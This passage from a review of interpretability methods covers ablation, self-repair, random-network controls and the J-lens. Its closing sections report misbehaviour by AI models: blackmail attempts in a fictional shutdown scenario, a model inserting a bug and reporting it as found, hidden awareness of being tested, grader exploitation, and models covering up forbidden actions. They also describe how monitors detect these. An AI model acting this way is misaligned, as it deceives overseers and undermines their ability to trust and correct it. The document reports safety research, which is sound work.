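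The researchers then asked whether a component's curvature changes when its importance does. They measured importance by how much the predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. Across training, curvature and importance had a typical correlation of 0.59. This fell to 0.15 after they controlled for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, so much of the original correlation may have arisen because both quantities drift during training.

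Changes from one checkpoint to the next gave better evidence, with a typical correlation of 0.51 after the same adjustments. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the typical importance of all the components, so curvature mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares. It can help show when the model is changing, but it is much less useful for identifying which component is responsible.

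Counting the directions in which the weights can't move freely gives a measure that is closer to the learning coefficient and was more specific to each component. Its correlation with changes in importance was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. This is probably because a circuit component can become more important along directions that already matter, without adding new ones.

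Curvature was also a poor guide to the joint effect of removing components that can stand in for one another. The eight heads in the first layer form such a group, and removing them all together does far more damage than the total from removing each one alone. The sum of their curvatures had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their separate effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing them together.

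The usual sampling program's estimates tracked how well the model came to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46. None of the more careful local measures did. The older results may therefore reflect real development, even though the program wasn't measuring quite what the theory describes.

All of this comes from a single training run and an artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the estimated coefficient and ablation ranked the components in a similar order on the artificial brackets, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation was 0.16.

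## What do interventions show, in brains and in networks?

Ji, Wang and Sun could test their geometric measurements only because they had already used ablations to find the components that close brackets. Olsson and colleagues likened ablation to brain injury and checkpoints to the brain's development. Stimulation and recordings from single cells also have counterparts in networks:

| In neuroscience | In a network | What it can show | What it leaves open |
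|---|---|---|---|
| Following development | Comparing checkpoints | Which structures and abilities appear together | Whether one causes the other |
| Studying injuries | Ablation | Whether the finished system needs a part for a task | What the part computes |
| Stimulating a region | Steering | Whether a change in activity is enough to change behaviour | Whether the behaviour normally arises this way |
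| Recording single cells | Finding what activates a neuron | What the activity goes along with | Whether later parts use it |

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of both injuring and stimulating language models, and compares them with two language disorders that follow brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech becomes fragmented, and in Wernicke's aphasia, it stays fluent but makes little sense. After the researchers knocked out attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, the model told the story of Cinderella in incoherent fragments. When they added a direction to the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, its story was fluent but irrelevant.

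Similar symptoms don't show that a model and a brain have a similar organisation. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damaging attention layers produces a different set of symptoms from damaging MLP layers, which is informative about the models. But the symptoms combined differently in the models than in patients, and the differences far outweighed the similarities.

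*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) uses a language model's errors to predict which brain lesion would cause similar errors in a person. For errors of meaning, it predicted damage to one of the brain's two main language pathways, the same one linked to such errors in patients. The researchers warn that this pattern may come from the patient data their prediction method learned from, and not from the language model, because the patients' errors already follow this division.

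### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the other candidate parts are disabled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a minimal example in which two units are each sufficient but neither is necessary. The network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. The units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

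Removing either A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other unit still carries the input. Each unit is therefore sufficient but not necessary. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's answers will find A alone or B alone, with no reason to prefer either. A different intervention reveals that both are connected to the output. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit containing only B would output 0.

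A part can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Removing a model's unembedding destroys its ability to do arithmetic, but also all its other abilities. Researchers therefore test at least two abilities after damaging a part. If the damage impairs one and spares the other, they call the result a dissociation.

A single dissociation is weak evidence, because one task may be more fragile than the other. If a model barely manages multiplication but finds copying easy, almost any damage will impair multiplication first. In a **double dissociation**, damaging one part impairs multiplication and spares copying, while damaging another part does the reverse. A difference in fragility can't explain both results.

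Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for a double dissociation between recalling facts and reasoning. They identified layers and heads that behaved differently on the two kinds of question, disabled them, and measured the change in accuracy:

| What they disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Recall circuits" | −15% | −2% |
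| "Reasoning circuits" | −3% | −14% |
| Control components | −2% | −2% |

This is the right pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper used only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is at most about five questions. The abstract reports the result for Qwen and LLaMA models, but the paper analyzes only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and leaves LLaMA and Mistral models to future work.

Another possible interpretation is that the experiment separated recall from copying rather than from reasoning. A typical reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so the answer is already in the prompt. A recall question such as "What is the capital of France?" requires a fact from the weights.

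*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes comparing patients' errors with those of a model whose architecture lacks something from the start, as an alternative to damaging a model. For example, researchers could compare models trained only on text with models trained on speech to test whether people have separate routes for reading by spelling and by sound. Researchers used one-layer transformers in a similar way in the argument about induction heads.

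### When later layers make up for the damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer usually did less harm than the loss of its own contribution to the answer would account for. One would expect at least that much harm, since later layers may also depend on the layer's output. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played.

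Researchers compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred token. The **direct effect** is how much the layer's own output adds to that logit. The **total effect** is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let all the later layers respond. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the later layers' responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit and now lowered it less.

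Here is how this can hide a component's importance, with invented numbers for the logit of the correct token:

| Component | Contribution normally | Contribution without head A |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A late MLP layer | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 6.6 |

Head A adds 3 to the logit, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.9. If another head, C, accounts for 1 of the 5 points in "everything else" and nothing compensates for its loss, removing C lowers the total by 1. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing them would put C above A, although A contributes three times as much.

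Removing A and B together lowers the total by 2.9, to 4.6, if the MLP layer stays at −0.4. Adding the losses from removing each one separately, 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, gives only 1.4. But researchers can't test every combination, because a model with 1,000 heads has almost 500,000 pairs.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation after the removal of single heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined it as

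self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the correct logit.

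Part of the effect doesn't involve any later head or neuron. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the last normalisation step divides it by a smaller scale factor and amplifies what is left. If S is the scale factor before the ablation, S′ the factor after it, and ΔD the change in the head's direct effect, then a head with nothing but the normalisation after it changes the logit by

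(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔD

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they consider this figure only a rough guide.

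Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied from text to text.

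Rushing and Nanda mention that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. This would make ablations of induction heads more trustworthy, but the remark is anecdotal. Few-shot accuracy hardly fell when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, but some other component may still have made up for the loss.

Researchers can still use ablation to find circuits, because components differ so much in importance that even a reduced effect usually stands out. They are most likely to misjudge components near the cut-off.

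### Why would a trained model compensate?

A model's ability to withstand the removal of layers seems useless, because no one removes them while people are using the model. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, was proposed earlier as the cause, but it can't be the whole explanation because McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without it.

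Compensation may be a by-product of something models do all the time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. Layers further apart showed no such pattern.

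Training produces the corrections. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, they were absent after 5% of training and visible by 21%, and they kept getting stronger. They also depend on the preceding layer's output. When the researchers doubled that output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer in some cases added part of the missing content. The researchers caution that such extreme changes might trigger some other repair mechanism.

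The corrections depend on the direction of the added vector v. In some directions the next layer responds with about −v, which cancels v, and in others it responds with about 0.5v, which reinforces it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer outputs several possible meanings and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might output both "thousand" and "million". They haven't tested this idea directly.

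Corrections like these would affect stimulation as well as injury. A steering vector that points in a direction the model cancels may have little effect unless it is very strong. Patrawala and colleagues think this may be why earlier researchers sometimes had to raise a feature to ten times its highest observed activity. But a vector that strong can also disturb the model in ways that its normal activity never would.

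### What to put in place of a removed part

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else, and the choice can decide the result. **Resample ablation** uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen text. Suppose a head writes 11 to some direction in half of all texts and 9 in the other half. On a text where it writes 11:

- zero ablation lowers the value by 11
- mean ablation lowers it by 1
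- resample ablation lowers it by 2 or leaves it unchanged

If a later neuron needs a value of at least 5 to become active, zero ablation switches the neuron off and the other two don't. Only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information about the text, and the neuron mainly depends on a constant. A researcher might still conclude from zero ablation that the head gives the neuron essential information.

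Rushing and Nanda compared all three kinds of ablation on an attention head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. On the tokens where the head contributed most, ablating it caused the normalisation step to amplify the rest of the residual stream in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the correct token's logit even where that head had been helping.

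Mean ablation can also produce values that never occur. If a head writes 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, the average may be 0, which represents neither, and the later layers never received that value in training. Resampling always gives a value that the head does produce, but that value may contradict the rest of the residual stream, for instance when this head signals a plural subject while another signals a singular one.

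The same problem affects patching and steering. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate a hidden pathway through the network that produces the result the researcher expected.

In a small invented example, two numbers in the stream are (1, 0) when the right answer is "French" and (−1, 0) when it is "German". No later layer uses the first number. Later layers would produce "French" if the second number were 1, but on real texts it is always 0. A researcher suspects that the average of the two numbers encodes the language. To test this, the researcher replaces the German text's average, −0.5, with the French text's average, 0.5. This adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 1). The model now answers "French",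 although it normally determines the language in some other way.

According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers found real cases of such dormant routes and then disagreed about how common they are. The paper adds test cases where the misleading interventions are known, so researchers can check methods for detecting them. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, to keep the model closer to its usual states.

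### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods give the right answer, because no one knows how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried these methods on a chip that people do understand, the MOS 6502. The Apple I and the Atari game console used this chip or a near-identical variant. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and every wire between them, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

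An engineering student would explain that this chip repeats a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. For example, an arithmetic unit made of simple adders might add two of these numbers. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would produce this kind of description.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference, and the remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. Some stopped only Donkey Kong, for example, but that doesn't show that they are specialized for Donkey Kong. These transistors do simple jobs, such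 as helping to add two digits, and a game fails without them only because of how it happens to use the chip.

A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend differently on two parts, but not that either part is specialised for its task. If one transistor in a chip is necessary only for running Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, the two meet the definition of a double dissociation, even though the chip has no separate mechanism for either game.

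The other methods did little better:

- **Recording single transistors.** The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it.
- **Averaging over regions.** The activity of whole areas showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were side effects of the computation.
- **Inferring influence from timing.** Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall they missed the influence in the opposite direction.
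- **Reducing the data to a few patterns.** Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, without showing what the chip did with these signals.

Jonas and Kording had plenty of data, since they could record everything and repeat it at will. One problem was that each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can do something like this with a language model, as they did when they used repeated random tokens to study induction.

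They also note that testing a hypothesis is much easier than finding one in the data. Olsson and colleagues had a hypothesis to test because they already knew how induction heads work in small models.

A chip designed by engineers differs from a brain or a trained network in many ways, so methods that fail on the chip might still work on the other two. But the chip should have been easier to analyze than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts.

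### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the task, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 unrelated measurements has a 5% chance of looking significant, about 50 will.

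*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The salmon's counterpart is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Earlier researchers had found features in such networks that seemed meaningful and circuits that seemed to explain their behaviour. The paper adds an example in which a randomly initialised BERT model was given 300 film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, could partly predict this.

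The correlations in that example are statistical accidents, like those in the salmon, but the probe's success can have another cause. Random layers scramble the input without destroying all the information in it. If "terrible" and "wonderful" start as different vectors, they usually remain different, and the probe can learn which is which. The probe then detects something about the words, even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

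The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test can take fairly little compute.

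The researchers compared trained models with random copies on three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. The third probe predicted the location of places on Earth from the activations of a small Pythia model, and the copies kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38% by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%, so the trained layers did contribute something.

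A probe that fails the test gives no evidence that training put the information in the layer, though the information may still be there. Passing is only weak evidence for a proposed mechanism, because a trained network can differ from a random one without using that mechanism. Researchers can choose comparisons that fit the question better, such as shuffled labels or a partly trained checkpoint. For induction heads, a checkpoint from just before the phase change would be a natural choice.

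Random networks don't help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well, as with units A and B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty, and then looking for interventions that distinguish them. These interventions are obvious in the example, but finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem.

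### What networks allow that brains don't

A researcher can run a network twice on the same text, change one number in the second run, and attribute every difference between the runs to that change. Doctors rarely have such a comparison for a stroke patient. The injury seldom follows the boundaries of one region, and other regions may gradually take over some of the damaged tissue's work. Networks also compensate for damage, but when their weights are fixed they do so within a single run, so researchers can record how each later layer responds. McGrath and colleagues discovered the compensation this way.

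McGrath and colleagues describe their situation as almost the reverse of most research into causes. They know a network's complete causal structure down to each parameter, can read every variable at once, and can perform any series of interventions. But they don't know what the parameters mean or which groups of them to treat as units.

Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to their chip that researchers have to a neural network, and it wasn't enough to explain how the chip worked. But researchers can also retrain a small network from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, with one change to its training, which Jonas and Kording couldn't do with their chip. The experiments with smeared keys, clamped activations and penalised grammatical attention each changed one thing during training.

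## What can be learned about the internals of frontier models?

Retraining a network with one change takes its training data, its code and enough computing power. For the most capable language models, only the developers have all three, and most other researchers can't even see the weights.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What it adds | Leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Open models |
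|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Tests of behaviour | Anyone with an account | Anyone |
| Final weights | Reading weights and activations, ablation, patching | Their developers | Anyone with suitable hardware, for families such as Llama and Qwen |
| Checkpoints | The order in which structures and abilities appear | Their developers | Anyone, for a few families such as Pythia and OLMo |
| Retraining | Tests of what a structure needs in order to form | Their developers, at great cost | Research groups, mostly with small models |

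For induction heads, outputs show only whether a model can continue a repeated sequence of random words. Researchers need the final weights to find and remove the heads, checkpoints to see when they formed, and the ability to retrain the model for experiments like the one with smeared keys.

People with the weights of an open model can also continue its training, which costs much less than training from scratch. Training large models from scratch is so expensive that most of the retraining experiments described so far used models with a billion parameters or fewer.

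Outsiders may soon get somewhat more access to Anthropic's models. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company. They would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, but might not run new experiments on a model's weights.

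### Extrapolating from open models

Most of what outsiders believe about the internals of frontier models is extrapolated from open models, on the reasoning that a mechanism found in models of many sizes probably exists in larger ones too. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gave this reasoning early support. It tracked the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same types of component appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual attention heads sometimes changed roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

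Newer tests show which conclusions from small models are risky to extrapolate to larger ones. Induction heads appear in many families of open models, but as models grew, these heads became less important for few-shot learning relative to function-vector heads. The layers that matter most for factual recall also differed between families. So it is fairly safe to assume that a frontier model has induction heads, but not that they contribute as much to few-shot learning as they do in a small model.

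Size is the easiest difference to close between frontier models and the models researchers can study, since Cammarata's neuron audits already cover open models with up to trillions of parameters. Differences in architecture are harder to close because developers of frontier models don't publish their designs. testingthewaters notes that no one outside the companies knows whether the recent findings about neurons apply to frontier models, but expects at least some to carry over, perhaps until fully recurrent designs become the norm.

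Frontier models also go through extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which they produce answers or actions and training strengthens the ones that score well. Many of the open models in earlier sections had only been pretrained. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in open models before and after fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. This is encouraging, but the models had been given specific flaws, such as hidden backdoors, and the finding may not hold for much longer training that teaches a model new skills.

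### How the J-lens works

Anthropic's researchers can study frontier models directly. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens translates the residual stream at a middle layer into a ranked list of words.

Suppose a researcher nudges the stream slightly at layer l and token position t. The later layers pass the nudge on, and the stream at the final layer changes, both at t and at later positions. For a small enough nudge, the change is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts:

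J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_l(t) is the stream at layer l and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same or a later position. To read a stream h, the researcher multiplies it by this average matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

Averaging over texts separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one text. In an invented example, a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.4 in each of ten texts. In one of them, a question about how many legs the animal has, it also raises the logit of "8" by 2. In that text, "8" looks like the direction's main meaning. The average increases over all ten texts are 0.4 for "spider" and 0.2 for "8", so "spider" ranks higher.

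An older method, the logit lens, skips J_l and applies the unembedding directly to the middle layer. This works well near the end of the model but less well earlier, where the same concept may have a different direction. The J-lens corrects for this difference, although its readouts are still mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The J-lens also has only one direction for each token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write.

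At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of these word directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such combinations the **J-space**, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the stream.

### What the tests on Claude showed

When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the answer. Replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". This is reassuring but not surprising, because the researchers built the lens from effects on the model's output.

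The tests of unspoken reasoning are more informative. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the stream's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped them, leaving the rest unchanged, and the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

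Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the animal swap worked because the "ant" direction already contains some of the direction for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also represented these intermediate concepts without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept, then split each average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part, which contained most of the variation, did so in 28%. The latter rate fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

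Two further experiments limit what a reader can conclude from a readout:

- **A word can appear without being used.** The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks.
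- **A model can use information that doesn't appear.** When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its lines in roughly the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. No numbers appeared in the readout until the researchers asked a question that required the count.

Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for likely next tokens, had similarly selective effects. When done over a wide enough range of layers, it reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The J-space is therefore most useful to an investigator when the model has not written out its reasoning.

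Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the **global workspace**, a neuroscientific theory in which many specialised processes in the brain share a small amount of information that people can report and reason with. They don't claim that Claude has the brain's full architecture, which includes recurrent connections that a transformer lacks. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their commentary followed several exchanges with Lindsey, and Anthropic changed its study partly in response, so the commentary is more like expert criticism during the work than an independent check.

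If a model reasons with the same representations it would use to explain itself, changing what it would say should change what it does. In the most demanding test of this idea, the researchers further trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when no one interrupted, which they had not trained directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the readout, and removing the directions for these words undid most of the improvement. The theory predicted this result before the training, so it is stronger evidence than a readout that seems to fit an answer the researchers have already seen.

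After post-training, the lens also found reactions from the Assistant's point of view, such as empathy or concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message. The base model's J-space did not reflect that point of view, so researchers who study only a base model would miss this change, even if the underlying mechanisms stayed the same.

### Tests on open models

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, but they can apply the lens to models with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, and demonstrate it on Qwen3.6-27B. The original lens averages Jacobians across positions in text, and very noisy Jacobians at some positions spoil the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group, and combines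 the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though they present this as an early result.

In *J-space, open models*, Elie reports a broader set of six experiments. An AI agent helped choose them, ran them almost autonomously and wrote most of the article. Elie is not an expert in the field and warns that the designs may not make sense to one.

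One experiment compared how lens directions are organised in different layers and models, using a similarity measure that is 1 when two sets of directions have the same geometry and near 0 when they are unrelated. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the layers fell into early, middle and late blocks, as in Claude. Different models compared at the same relative depth scored about 0.5–0.7, while two fits of the lens to the same model scored 0.997. This supports some extrapolation between models, but related words probably have similar directions in any good language model, so the score doesn't show that the models reason in the same way.

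Another experiment tested a literal reading of the workspace idea: if the middle layers hold information, a nudge there should influence later tokens for longer than a nudge elsewhere. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the effects of nudges in the early layers lasted longer than those in the middle. In one middle layer of a Qwen model, 26% of the effect at a distance of 12 tokens remained at 96 tokens. An earlier test had put this figure at 56%, but its texts were only 128 tokens long.

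This counts against the literal reading. It doesn't count against the swap experiments, which concern how the model uses a concept rather than how long an average nudge lasts. The data are public, and the agent recalculated every number from the saved results. Recalculating protects against copying errors but not against a badly designed experiment, so the findings are best treated as leads for specialists to check.

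### Internal evidence in safety assessments

Anthropic now uses evidence from new models' internals when it assesses them, often to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use.

The strongest example is an experiment on Sonnet 4.5. In a fictional scenario, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then said in its reasoning that this was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

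The intervention is good evidence that these directions help prevent blackmail in this scenario, but weaker evidence that the model avoids blackmail because it suspects a test. Removing 28 directions may also disturb other kinds of reasoning or push the activations outside their normal range. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

Readouts without an intervention support weaker conclusions. During an audit of Opus 4.5, the model received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored them in its answer, while the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In a test of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and prepared to report it as a bug it had found. The lens showed "panic" as the plan changed and "fake" as the model decided to add the bug. These readouts fit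 the obvious interpretation, but the researchers selected them from very many positions and words, and the Spanish passage shows that a word in the readout may have no effect on the task.

Evidence about a model's internals is stronger when different methods agree. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed that it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods. Such confirmation matters because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a description could contain enough correct information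 to reconstruct the activation and still include details that the model didn't represent.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured how often this happened. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that the internal evidence pointed to possible suspicion of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. For individual turns, the results were:

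| Result | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness of a test found | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal evidence | 9.4% |
| Internal evidence only | 6.5% |
| Model mentioned a test, without clear internal evidence | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The internal method found far more suspicion than appeared in the model's outputs. But the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the method found clear internal evidence in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of all turns). It could miss many unspoken cases too, and some of the 6.5% may be false alarms. The figures support the conclusion that unspoken suspicion exists, but give only a rough estimate of how common it is.

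Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview during training. *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes, describes a system that regularly sampled transcripts and checked them for learned features related to deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). This is a good way to choose transcripts for closer inspection, but a feature's label alone can't establish what the model intended, especially since *White-Box Interpretability* lists some labels as broad as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

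Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains a similar analysis. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes and tried to exploit the grader in 6%. These episodes came from coding environments where exploiting the grader was a particular risk, so the percentages don't describe the model's behaviour in general.

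### The change of priorities in 2026

Anthropic now prioritizes work like this over the long effort to decompose whole models. One practical reason Lindsey gives in the December 2026 update is that developers have mainly caught problems by reading what models write, and this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

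The other reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

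Neither monitoring a model for misbehaviour nor investigating a single event requires a complete account of the model. Monitoring requires only a signal that reliably accompanies misbehaviour, and an investigation requires only enough evidence to choose between explanations of the event. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar approach at Google DeepMind, where the team chooses problems it is well placed to solve and measures its progress with experiments.

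Partial methods may miss whatever they weren't designed to find. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out a well-practised kind of misbehaviour without involving the J-space, just as it breaks lines without numbers appearing in the readout. A complete account of the model would close this gap, which is one reason to keep working towards it.

Many researchers still try to reverse-engineer neural networks. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and lists Olah, Bushnaq and Gao among them. Cammarata argues that researchers can go back to studying networks directly, and wants AI agents to test proposed explanations by running far more experiments on neurons and circuits than human researchers ever could.
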